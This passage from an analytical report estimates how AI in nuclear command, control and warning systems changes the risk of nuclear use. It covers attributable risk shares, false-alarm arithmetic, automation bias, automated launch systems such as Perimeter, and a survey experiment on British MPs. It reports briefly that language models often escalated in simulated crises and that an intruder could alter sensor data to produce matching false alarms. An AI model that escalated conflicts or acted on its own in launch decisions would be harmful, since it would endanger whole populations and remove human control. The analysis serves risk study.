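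Marginal risk is also a narrower measure than AI's share of nuclear risk, because it covers the effect of one release while all the others remain available. If five companies sold equivalent targeting software, each product would have a marginal risk of zero because withdrawing it alone would change nothing, even if the software as a whole had doubled the risk of war. The timing of the comparison matters too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that a comparison at release doesn't show how much harm a model could do later, partly because users can modify it. Similarly, a warning system that is safe when first installed may become less safe once operators stop checking its output.

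### "No AI" is not one world

The world without AI depends on which systems the analyst removes, from what date, and what replaces them. The table shows how much the choice of systems could matter if the actual risk were 0.5% a year. The other figures are invented.

| What the comparison removes | What remains | R0 | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in NC3 | AI in conventional forces, civilian AI, the race to build AI | 0.52% | −4% |
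| All military AI | Civilian AI, the race to build AI | 0.44% | 12% |
| All AI, including the race to build it | Other sources of rivalry | 0.38% | 24% |

In this example, AI in NC3 slightly reduces the risk by filtering out false alarms, while AI in conventional forces increases it. AI therefore reduces the risk if the question covers only NC3, but increases it if the question covers all military AI.

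The last row is the hardest to estimate. If competition over AI makes the United States and China more hostile to each other, removing AI also removes that hostility, and the analyst has to guess what the two countries would have quarrelled about instead. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) discusses the same problem in medicine. Removing one risk factor also changes the factors it influences, and the usual calculations ignore these indirect effects. For example, people who exercise more may have fewer strokes partly because their blood pressure falls. An analyst who removes AI but keeps international tension at its actual level likewise counts only part of AI's effect.

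Some published questions imply a narrower comparison than any in the table. One policy in the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues was a moratorium on high-risk AI models in NC3 and a shared framework for assessing their risk. The policy covered the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, so the comparison world still has AI in the other four nuclear-armed states, in all conventional forces, and in any NC3 system that doesn't count as high-risk.

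The date at which AI is removed matters because armed forces adapt to the tools they have. If they had never had machine learning, they would have bought other equipment and trained people to use it. Removing it tomorrow would take away systems that their staff and plans now depend on, which might make the world more dangerous for a while than if they had never adopted AI. An early date changes more history too, since wars of the past decade might have gone differently. A forecast can also be made with AI frozen at its present level instead of removed. This gives the share of future risk due to further progress in AI, which may be very different from the share due to AI as a whole.

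The share of risk due to AI can be positive or negative, depending on what is assumed to replace AI. Suppose, for illustration, that false alarms reach senior commanders once a year with machine learning, twice a year with older rule-based software, and once every two years with a larger staff of analysts. If each alarm is equally dangerous, machine learning halves this part of the risk compared with the older software, so the attributable share is −100%. Compared with the analysts, it doubles this part of the risk, so the share is 50%.

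For a government deciding how to use AI, the most useful comparison is probably a world in which armed forces use whatever they would most likely have used instead of machine learning. The effects of the race to build AI deserve a separate estimate, because no defence ministry can stop that race by changing its own equipment.

Treating AI as either present or absent can also distort the result. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* describes an example in which researchers applied Swedish estimates to the United States, where levels of exposure were different. Sorting people into two exposure categories gave an attributable share of 25%, but sorting them into three gave 15%. An estimate of the effect of "AI in NC3" based on American exercises might be just as misleading for Pakistan if Pakistani forces used AI less or for other tasks.

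### What AI causes and what it reveals

It might seem possible to estimate R0 from the states or years in which armed forces make little use of AI. This would work only if they were otherwise similar. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all years are tense, and that armed forces rely on AI in 80% of tense years and 20% of calm ones. The risk of nuclear use is 1% in a tense year and 0.2% in a calm one, and AI has no effect on either figure. Since 80% of the years with AI are tense,

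- risk in years with AI = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 0.2% = 0.84%;
- risk in years without AI = 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.36%.

The comparison suggests a relative risk of 2.3 and an attributable share of 57%, although the true share is zero. Tension is a confounder, a factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that keeps the two ideas apart. P(use | no AI) is the risk in cases where we observe no AI, which is 0.36% in this example. P(use | do(no AI)) is the risk if someone removed AI and changed nothing else except through the effects of removing it, which is 0.6%. *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* defines the attributable share in this form:

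attributable share = (P(use) − P(use | do(no AI))) ÷ P(use).

The overall risk P(use) is also 0.6%, so the formula correctly gives zero.

The 2024 survey contains both kinds of question. Williams and colleagues asked participants to consider only causal effects when answering questions about policies, but not when answering questions about events, such as an invasion of Taiwan. They explained the difference to participants with the example of an arms control agreement between the United States and Russia. Such an agreement might lower someone's forecast because it limits the number of weapons, or because it shows that relations have improved. Participants were to count only the first of these reasons.

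The wording would matter in the same way for AI. Someone who learned that China had given AI a large role in its nuclear warning system might raise their forecast because the system could fail. They might also conclude that Beijing feared a surprise attack, and that fear would remain without the system. Only the danger of failure belongs in AI's share. It is therefore better to ask for causal effects, although forecasters may find the instruction hard to follow. A moratorium accepted by five rival powers would be such strong evidence of good relations that it's difficult to imagine the moratorium without them.

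### When causes interact

AI may be more dangerous in some conditions than in others. The following annual risks of nuclear use are invented to show how this affects the shares.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without high tension | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| With high tension | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Suppose that the actual world has both AI and high tension, so R1 is 1.2%.

- Removing AI lowers the risk to 0.8%, a cut of 33%.
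- Removing the tension lowers it to 0.5%, a cut of 58%.
- Removing both lowers it to 0.4%, a cut of 67%.

The separate cuts add up to 92%, while removing both AI and tension cuts the risk by 67%. AI alone adds 0.1 points to the risk and tension alone adds 0.4, but together they add 0.8. The remaining 0.3 points arise only when both are present, so removing either one eliminates them, and adding the two cuts counts them twice. Epidemiologists call this synergism, which Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, describe as the existence of cases that need both factors. If every nuclear attack needed both AI and tension, each factor would have a share of 100%.

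In the 2024 survey, for example, the median estimates of how much six policies would each reduce the risk add up to 94%, but the median estimate for all six together was 50%. Overlap between the policies could easily explain much of the gap, although medians of different questions need not add up exactly.

If AI accounts for 33% of the risk, 67% would remain without AI. It would be a mistake to say that everything else accounts for 67%, because AI's share overlaps with that of tension, which accounts for 58% of the total. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes similar reasoning about breast cancer, where people have taken a share of about 25% for the main known risk factors to imply that 75% of the disease is unexplained.

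The example also shows why Hannart and Naveau's rule matters. Adding AI to the calm world raises the risk by 0.1 points, while removing it from the actual world lowers the risk by 0.4 points. An analyst who measured AI's effect in the calm world would understate its present contribution by a factor of four.

One way to make the shares add up is to remove the factors one after another. Eide and Gefeller introduced this method in 1995, according to Ferguson and colleagues. If AI is removed first, its share is 33%, and removing the tension afterwards cuts another 33% of the original risk. If the tension is removed first, its share is 58%, and AI's is only 8%. Both orders give a total of 67%, but AI's share is four times as large when it is removed first. Averaging over the two orders gives AI 21% and tension 46%.

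This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a coalition among its members. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) proves that two climate-science methods for dividing up interactions, "linear-sum" and "shared-interaction", both give Shapley values for any number of factors.

According to *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025), the Shapley value is the only measure that meets a set of four conditions:

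- The contributions add up to the total.
- A factor that never changes the risk gets zero.
- Two factors with identical effects get equal amounts.
- If the risk is a sum of parts, such as separate pathways, a factor's contribution to the whole is the sum of its contributions to the parts.

With two factors, the rule splits the interaction equally. AI gets its own 0.1 points plus half of the shared 0.3, for a total of 0.25 points, or 21% of 1.2%. Tension gets its own 0.4 points plus the other 0.15, for a total of 0.55 points, or 46%.

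The equal split is a convention about fairness, and it depends on how the analyst lists the factors. Suppose that "high tension" consists of a territorial dispute and a breakdown in communication, and raises the risk only when both are present. The shared 0.3 points are then split among three factors instead of two, so AI gets 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 points and its share falls from 21% to 17%, although nothing about AI or the risk has changed. Averaging over orders also ignores the possibility that AI causes some of the tension.

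Shapley shares are useful for a chart whose parts have to add up, but they do not measure how much a government would reduce the risk by removing AI while the tension lasts. In this example, that reduction is 33%.

### Negative shares

If AI lowers the risk, the excess risk and the attributable share are both negative. The same happens in climate science, because warming makes some extremes, such as cold spells, less likely. *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) focuses on the attributable share partly because that measure covers both decreases and increases in risk.

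Negative shares are awkward to interpret because the share can never exceed 100% but has no lower limit. If AI cut the annual risk from 0.5% to 0.1%, its share would be −400%. When AI lowers the risk, it is clearer to divide by R0 and say that AI prevents (R0 − R1) ÷ R0 of the risk, which is 80% in this example.

Averages of shares are unreliable when AI could either raise or lower the risk. Suppose that R0 is 0.5% and an analyst thinks R1 is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9%. The expected excess risk is zero, but the two possible shares are −400% and 44%. Their average is −178%, which wrongly suggests that AI greatly reduces the risk. An analyst should average R1 and R0 first and then calculate the share.

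AI's share can also be close to zero because large effects cancel out. If AI adds 0.2 percentage points to the annual risk by shortening the time for decisions and removes 0.2 by catching false alarms, its share is zero. A government could still reduce the risk by keeping AI out of the decisions and using it to check alarms.

### Whether AI caused a particular attack

Suppose that AI's share of the risk is 20% and someone then uses a nuclear weapon. It is tempting to conclude that there is a 20% chance that AI caused the attack. Hannart and Naveau distinguish the planner, who wants to know beforehand what to do about a possible cause, from the judge, who wants to know afterwards whether it was responsible. Pearl's "probability of necessity" addresses the judge's question:

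PN = P(no attack if AI had been absent | AI was present and the attack happened).

Tian and Pearl (2013) show in *Probabilities of Causation* that this probability equals the attributable share if there is no confounding and the factor never prevents the event. If the factor sometimes prevents the event, the attributable share is only a lower bound on the probability, and for rare events the upper bound is 100%.

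AI probably violates the second assumption, because the same kind of system could catch one false alarm and create another. In a hypothetical example, the same 1,000 years contain five nuclear attacks with AI and four without it. The following combinations all fit those totals.

| Attacks AI prevents | Attacks AI causes | Attributable share | Chance that AI caused a given attack |
|---|---|---|---|
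| 0 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 3 | 20% | 60% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 100% |

The same can happen when AI makes the world safer overall. If there were six attacks without AI, and AI prevented three of them and caused two others, there would be five. AI's share would be −20%, but AI would have caused 40% of the attacks that happened.

Courts have often treated a relative risk above 2 as showing that an exposure more likely than not caused a person's illness, because the attributable share is then above half. Tian and Pearl consider this rule conservative when there is no confounding. But *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, notes that a relative risk below 2 does not make causation unlikely. So a relative risk of 1.25 for AI would not justify concluding, after a nuclear attack, that AI probably didn't cause it.

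Tian and Pearl illustrate confounding with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients who received the drug died, as did 14 in 1,000 who did not. The attributable share is 2/16, or 12.5%, which seems to favour the manufacturer. But among patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users died. Half of these patients took the drug, so the non-users who died made up 14 in 1,000 of the whole group. In the trial, the same proportion died without the drug. So everyone who would have died without the drug had avoided it, and the drug must have caused all the deaths among its users. The probability of necessity is therefore 100%, eight times the attributable share.

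States also choose whether to adopt AI, and their choice may depend on how much danger they are in. No trial can assign AI to nuclear powers at random, so nobody could correct for this the way Tian and Pearl do. But investigators would have evidence about the attack itself, such as what the warning systems showed and what the leader believed. That evidence should usually count for more than a general share.

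They would also have to avoid defining the event too narrowly. Hannart and Naveau note that without human influence, "global warming" could happen quite often if it means any upward trend in temperature, but a trend as large as the observed one would be nearly impossible. Similarly, "a nuclear attack ordered after a false warning from an AI system" cannot happen without AI, so its attributable share is 100% by definition. We can't tell from that share whether the two countries would have fought a nuclear war anyway.

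### Wars merely brought forward

AI might bring forward an attack that would have happened later anyway. In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, Greenland and Robins (1988) warned against reading an attributable fraction as the likelihood that an exposure caused a particular illness. They distinguished two kinds of case, which *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* defines. An "excess case" would not have occurred by the end of the study period without the exposure. An "etiologic case" is any case that the exposure helped to cause, including one that would have occurred later in the period anyway. The attributable share counts only excess cases. *Causal models in epidemiology* concludes that the usual methods therefore generally understate the proportion of cases caused, by an unknown amount.

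*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two people exposed to a hazard and their unexposed twins. One exposed person dies early in the study, and their twin dies later but before the study ends. The other exposed person and their twin both survive. One of the two exposed people and one of the two unexposed people have died, so the relative risk is 1 and the attributable share is zero, even though the exposure shortened a life. A court might well hold the exposure responsible, since according to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts also count something as a cause if the event would otherwise have happened later.

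Suppose a dispute would lead to a nuclear attack in 2040 without AI and in 2030 with it. If we count attacks only up to 2035, we attribute the whole attack to AI, but if we count up to 2045, we attribute none of it to AI, because both worlds have had one attack by then. This problem may be less common for wars than for deaths, because everyone eventually dies, whereas a crisis that passes peacefully may never return.

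The share depends on the period chosen, even when the annual rates are constant. The results below use rates of 0.5% a year in the actual world and 0.4% without AI.

| Period | Probability of use with AI | Probability of use without AI | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5% | 0.4% | 20% |
| 20 years | 9.5% | 7.7% | 19% |
| 100 years | 39% | 33% | 16% |
| 500 years | 92% | 87% | 6% |

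The share shrinks because nuclear use becomes likely in both worlds if the period is long enough. At these rates, the difference is negligible over the 20-year horizons common in surveys. For longer periods, annual rates or the average wait until nuclear use are better measures to compare. Here the average wait is 200 years with AI and 250 without it, so AI brings the first use forward by 50 years on average.

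## How AI could change warning, advice and launch

AI could change the risk of nuclear use at three points inside NC3: when warning centres judge whether an attack is under way, when staff advise a leader, and when an order goes out to the forces. Public debate and governments' promises have focused on the launch decision. But as far as outsiders can tell, armed forces are adopting AI mostly for warning and advice.

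### What is publicly known by late 2026

American early warning was partly automated long before machine learning. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes the systems that detect and track missile launches as semi-automated, and thinks AI could improve how staff process, verify and present sensor data.

US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, talks publicly about its use of AI in general terms. Its commander said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help to interpret vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Military technology analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp described a more modest role for AI to War on the Rocks (2026). They said the Pentagon was giving nuclear operations lower priority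 than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although it was adding AI to the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications. The two accounts are compatible if Strategic Command uses AI mainly to sift data, and not yet to judge warnings.

The Pentagon wants a single network, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, to link sensors and weapons across all the services, with AI to organise and analyse the incoming information. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that one of the five lines of effort in the network's strategy is to include nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Nuclear commanders could then receive information from the same AI systems as commanders of conventional forces.

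Much less is public about other countries. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) says that the Chinese and Russian armed forces are also racing to put AI into nuclear command and control, but does not identify specific systems.

### What governments have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, one of two former American officials interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, suggested such a statement at the White House in 2021 and remembers that Defense Department staff found the idea odd. Britain and France made similar commitments in 2022.

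Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, and in their accounts of the meeting both governments affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, the other former official, says this statement is much simpler than the American policy. He would not call it an agreement, but he thinks it shows that the two countries have the same intent.

According to SIPRI, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had promised human control by mid-2025, which must mean five. The fifth is presumably a state that endorsed the 2024 summit document on military AI that SIPRI cites. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Delegating Destruction* that Russia has made no such pledge.

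Attempts to go further have achieved little. A UN General Assembly resolution in December 2025 called for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems. No nuclear-armed state supported it, according to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, a Russian news report that needs confirming from a better source. The same report, citing the *South China Morning Post*, described talks on a three-way commitment before the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI. In *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) saw few tangible results from President Trump's trip.

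The existing promises leave room for most uses of AI. A president who orders a launch after reading a false warning from a machine-learning model has still made the decision personally. McGuire considers "no AI in NC3" a serious misreading of the American position and expects AI throughout the system, except in the decision to use the weapons. The Arms Control Association notes that governments have not agreed on how to define human control or how to hold each other to it.

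According to Vaddi, how each country is adding AI to its armed forces is a "well-kept secret". Outsiders don't know which models help judge warnings, how often those models are wrong, or what operators must do when a model's output conflicts with radar data. Analysts therefore can't list the AI systems to remove when they imagine a world without AI, and they have to allow for the possibility that AI in NC3 has so far had almost no effect.

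### How much to believe an alarm

Suppose that a warning system regularly assesses whether an attack is under way. Let p be the chance of an attack before the system reports (the prior), d the chance that it detects a real attack, and f the chance that it raises an alarm when there is none. By Bayes' rule,

P(attack, given an alarm) = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f).

A warning system might, for illustration, have a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 assessments. On a quiet day, the prior probability of an attack might be one in a million. In 100 million assessments there would then be 100 real attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms, so an alarm would mean about a 1% chance of a real attack. In a severe crisis, with a prior of one in a hundred, the same alarm would mean a 99% chance.

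The table shows how two kinds of improvement would change these results.

| Prior | Original system | Detection raised to 99.9% | False alarms cut to 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |

Better detection hardly changes the chance that an alarm is real, because the original system already catches nearly every attack. Reducing false alarms raises that chance far more, but the false-alarm rate would still have to fall to 1 in 100 million before an alarm on a quiet day meant a 99% chance of attack.

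Showing that a system is that good would be very difficult. To establish a false-alarm rate below 1 in 10,000 at the usual 95% level, testers would need about 30,000 assessments in a row without a false alarm, or nearly three and a half years at one an hour. For 1 in 100 million they would need 300 million. The result would also hold only for conditions like those in the tests. SIPRI lists brittleness, which means that a model may fail on inputs unlike its training examples, among the weaknesses of military AI. A crisis could produce many such inputs, including jamming, unusual troop movements and conventional missile attacks. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that there is little real-world data on nuclear war for training a model.

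AI can also do harm or good by changing the prior, which in practice is what a leader believes before an alarm. Suppose an AI system summarises intelligence on a rival's military exercise and wrongly describes it as preparation for an attack. If this raises the leader's prior from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, an alarm from the original system makes the leader 99% sure of an attack instead of 50% sure, even though no sensor has become less reliable. A summary that correctly identified the exercise would lower the prior and make the leader less likely to believe the same false alarm.

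### When two sensors make the same mistake

If a satellite and a radar each have the error rates above and err independently, both would raise a false alarm in only 1 in 100 million assessments. Two alarms would then mean a 99% chance of attack, even on a quiet day.

The benefit depends on that independence. Suppose that some of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the second.

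| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Chance of attack when both sensors raise an alarm (prior of one in a million) |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| All | 1% |

AI could give satellite and radar warnings a common cause of error where none existed. If one model interprets both sets of data, a flaw in the model can affect both. Two separate models may also share a flaw if engineers trained them on the same simulated attacks. An intruder who can alter the data before it reaches the model could produce matching false alarms. Older software can produce matching errors too, as happened at NORAD in 1979, when direct checks with the sensor sites exposed the mistake. AI would be more dangerous if it replaced those checks than if it ran alongside them.

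AI could also reduce the existing risk that one false alarm fools several people at once. A model might help by checking whether solar glare or a scientific rocket launch set off the alarm.

### Fewer alarms, but more trust in them

Accident models multiply the number of false alarms that reach a leader each year by the chance of launch per alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that without AI, 0.1 false alarms a year reach a leader, who would launch in response to 1% of them. The annual rate of launch is then 0.10%. If AI halves the number of alarms to 0.05 a year but raises the chance of launch per alarm to 3%, the rate rises to 0.15%. The relative risk for this pathway is then 1.5, and a third of the pathway's risk is attributable to AI.

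| Chance of launch per alarm with AI | Annual rate with 0.05 alarms a year | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.025% | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.5 |
| 2% | 0.10% | 1 |
| 3% | 0.15% | 1.5 |

If AI multiplies the number of alarms by *a* and the chance of launch per alarm by *b*, it multiplies the risk of launch by *ab*. AI lowers the risk only if *b* is less than 1/*a*. For example, halving the number of alarms lowers the risk as long as the chance of launch per alarm less than doubles.

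Leaders could reasonably become somewhat more willing to launch in response to an alarm if the warning system produced fewer false ones. In the quiet-day example, halving the false-alarm rate doubles the chance that an alarm is real, from 1% to 2%. If that made leaders twice as likely to launch after each alarm, the risk of launching on a false alarm would stay the same. A cautious leader wouldn't launch at either probability, though, and would get the full benefit of fewer alarms.

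American operators once dealt with dozens or hundreds of minor alarms a year. Staff who see one alarm in five years get less practice and may be worse at recognising a false one. SIPRI also warns that operators who rely on AI can lose their skills.

### Automation bias

The larger worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output uncritically and trust the system more than its record justifies. Schwartz and Horowitz fear that the next officer in Stanislav Petrov's position might simply believe the machine.

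A small amount of such deference would be enough to produce the 3% in the example. Suppose that leaders who judge an alarm for themselves launch in response to 1% of false alarms, and that leaders who defer to the system launch in response to half of them. If leaders defer in 4% of cases, the overall chance is

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 50% ≈ 3%.

However, there is little direct evidence about how often leaders would defer. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a survey of 85 experts in which a large majority thought that emerging technologies such as AI increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation, but the survey measured experts' expectations rather than leaders' behavior. Writers on the subject often cite the automated flight-control system involved in fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars of market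 value within minutes. These cases show that automated systems can fail badly and quickly, but they are not evidence of how readily a president would believe a warning.

People can also trust machines too little. In the first of Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments, members of the British public thought accidental nuclear use was 13 percentage points more likely when a computer controlled the launch. A leader who shared that suspicion might discount an AI warning, which would lower the chance of launch on a false alarm, but the same suspicion would also reduce the benefit of a correct "all clear".

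AI's effect on advice is similarly uncertain. The Arms Control Association worries that an algorithm will give commanders under pressure a list of options that leaves out creative ways to end a crisis. Language models have often escalated in simulated crises, as Fujimoto and Benz note, so a list from such a model might be biased towards force. How much this matters depends on whether leaders treat the list as complete or as one opinion among several.

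### Time to decide

In the model by Barrett and colleagues, the chance that an alarm is still unexplained when time runs out is e^(−w/y), where w is the number of minutes leaders have to decide and y is the average number of minutes operators take to explain an alarm. AI could change both w and y, but the chance depends only on their ratio.

| Situation | w (minutes) | y (minutes) | Chance the alarm is still unexplained |
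|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent attack by land-based missiles | 16 | 3.5 | 1% |
| AI halves the time needed to explain it | 16 | 1.75 | 0.01% |
| AI halves the time available | 8 | 3.5 | 10% |
| AI halves both | 8 | 1.75 | 1% |
| Apparent attack from a nearby submarine | 2 | 3.5 | 56% |
| The same, with AI halving the time needed | 2 | 1.75 | 32% |

Optimists expect AI to speed up checking or provide earlier warning. In *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their study, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe the argument that earlier warning would give leaders more time to consider a response. In this model, that could reduce the danger a hundredfold when leaders have 15 minutes, but by less than half when they have two minutes.

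Pessimists expect AI to shorten the time leaders have to decide. Tracking a missile with AI doesn't change its flight time, so any such effect must be indirect. Faster conventional operations could force leaders to make more decisions at once, or armed forces could use the time AI saves to act sooner instead of thinking for longer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) questions whether human control means much if events move so quickly that people have to rely on AI to keep up.

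### Perimeter and automated launch

An automated launch system removes the leader's decision altogether, so it needs a separate estimate. The closest known example is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War and which may still be active in some form. It was rule-based and only partly automatic. Once someone had switched it on, it worked as follows, according to Schwartz and Horowitz:

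1. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors looked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
2. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the Soviet leadership.
3. If it could not, it assumed that the leaders were dead and passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

The officer still had to decide. The system was meant to guarantee retaliation even after a strike had killed the leadership. In that respect, it could make a nuclear war less likely, because a leader who is sure of retaliation has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American equivalent in 2019, arguing that faster and stealthier weapons leave a president too little time to respond.

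Schwartz and Horowitz examine a more aggressive use, in which a state automates the launch decision to make its nuclear threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war against a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be disastrous for the side that made it. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the car. Handing the launch decision to a computer could similarly make the threat believable, because fear of retaliation would not stop the computer from launching. If this works, states have an incentive to automate.

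### The experiment on British MPs and the public

To test the idea, Schwartz and Horowitz described an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision to launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the arrangement.

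The table shows the effect of the automated version compared with the one under Putin's control.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Design | Each person read one version | Each person read one version | Each MP read both, in random order |
| Believed chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO attacks | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% for both) |
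| Support for attacking anyway | Lower | No significant difference | 9 points lower |
| Believed chance of accidental use | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed an attack, compared with 10.9% of the others. Total support for an attack stayed between 42% and 47%, so automation was far from decisive. The second study dropped a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. This made the two versions more alike and may explain why automation had a weaker effect on support.

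The MPs were less willing to attack when the threat was automated, yet they didn't think Russia was any more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. With only 117 respondents, some of the pattern may also be due to chance.

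The respondents also knew for certain that the system was switched on, which a real government would have trouble proving. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a shorter account of the work, that a state would hardly show its source code to an enemy, and that any state could bluff. They add that most leaders are unlikely to take such an extreme step, but that a leader who is losing a war or fears a strike on the capital might.

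The experiment measures only whether the target backs down. The probability of nuclear use in such a crisis is

P(NATO attacks) × P(launch, given an attack) + P(NATO holds back) × P(false trigger).

Suppose, for illustration, that under human control NATO attacks with a probability of 50%, Putin then launches with a probability of 10%, and there are no false triggers. The risk is 5%. Suppose automation then reduces the chance of a NATO attack by nine points, to 41%, which assumes that the government's choice shifts as much as the MPs' support did. The risk would stay below 5% only if the chance of launch after an attack were at most 12%. A system built to launch automatically would presumably be far more likely to launch. If its chance of launching after an attack were 90%, the first part of the formula alone would give a risk of 37%.

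A system left on for 30 days could also trigger falsely. If it makes one assessment an hour, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 per assessment, the chance of this is 7%. Including it raises the total risk to about 41%, eight times the risk under human control. So automated threats could be persuasive and still make nuclear war much more likely in the crises where leaders use them. Their contribution to the annual rate also depends on how often leaders use them, which may be almost never.

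### How AI could lower the risk

The argument that AI could help starts with the mistakes staff already make with older tools. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that automated systems might become less accident-prone than people as the technology develops.

Fewer false alarms would reduce the risk most directly. McGuire, who helped shape the American promise of human control, thinks AI will greatly improve early warning and detection. If AI cut the alarms reaching a leader from 0.1 to 0.02 a year, the annual rate in the earlier example would fall from 0.10% to 0.04%, even if automation bias doubled the chance of launch per alarm. A country whose rival has few missiles may benefit less, because its staff have less data to sort through.

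A government could also use AI only to question alarms, never to raise them. Suppose such a filter dismissed 90% of false alarms and 1% of real ones. An alarm that passed the filter on a quiet day would then mean a 9% chance of attack instead of 1%, and the system would still detect 98% of attacks. A state with submarines hidden at sea could accept the extra missed warnings because it could retaliate later, but a state that fears losing its whole arsenal in a first strike might not.

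Better detection also makes the absence of an alarm more reassuring, a benefit not included in the calculations about alarms. Leaders in a crisis may fear that an attack has begun without their knowledge, and they have less reason to strike first if they trust the system to detect one. If they put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100 beforehand and the system detects 99% of attacks, the absence of an alarm reduces that chance to about 1 in 10,000. With 99.9% detection, it falls to about 1 in 100,000.

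AI might also make communications more reliable. Defenders can use it to find weaknesses in NC3 before intruders do, and cybersecurity is one of the few uses of AI in NC3 that outside analysts have confirmed. Reliable links let a leader check a warning, cancel an order or restrain a commander in the field. They would also make a system like Perimeter less likely to treat a broken cable as a sign that the leadership is dead.

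These benefits are plausible, and some need only modest technology. The main objection is that they depend on how people use the system. A tool bought to check alarms can become the main source of warning once commanders get used to it, and a rival can't see from outside whether this has happened.

### Which data would show the direction of the effect

The most useful evidence would be the number of alarms at each stage of the warning process before and after a country introduced AI. If minor alarms fell from 100 a year to 50, about eight weeks of records would, on average, give odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. For alarms as rare as the old Threat Assessment Conferences, which occurred slightly less than once a year, reaching the same odds for a halving would take about 17 years. Alarm counts from the early stages can therefore provide evidence quickly, but they do not show whether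 the most serious false alarms have also become rarer.

Warning centres could measure shared errors by feeding false signals to one sensor at a time and recording how often the AI system wrongly reports that the sensors agree. During exercises, they could also record how long staff take to explain an alarm with and without AI, and whether commanders use any time AI saves to check the alarm.

Measuring automation bias would take an experiment in which officers and officials face realistic false alarms and only some of them, chosen at random, receive AI advice. Researchers would need roughly 760 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 3% rate of launch recommendations from a 1% rate, at the usual 5% significance level. No government has that many people with authority over nuclear weapons. Researchers would have to recruit substitutes, or measure something more common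 than a launch recommendation, such as how often participants ask for a second source.

Governments hold most of the necessary records and have good reasons to keep them secret. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends regular independent "fail-safe" reviews of nuclear systems, updated to cover AI. These reviews could at least give each government an answer about its own forces. A state could share part of that answer without revealing its false-alarm rate or its procedures, because calculating the relative risk requires only the two ratios, a and b.

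## How AI could change the military balance and the course of a war

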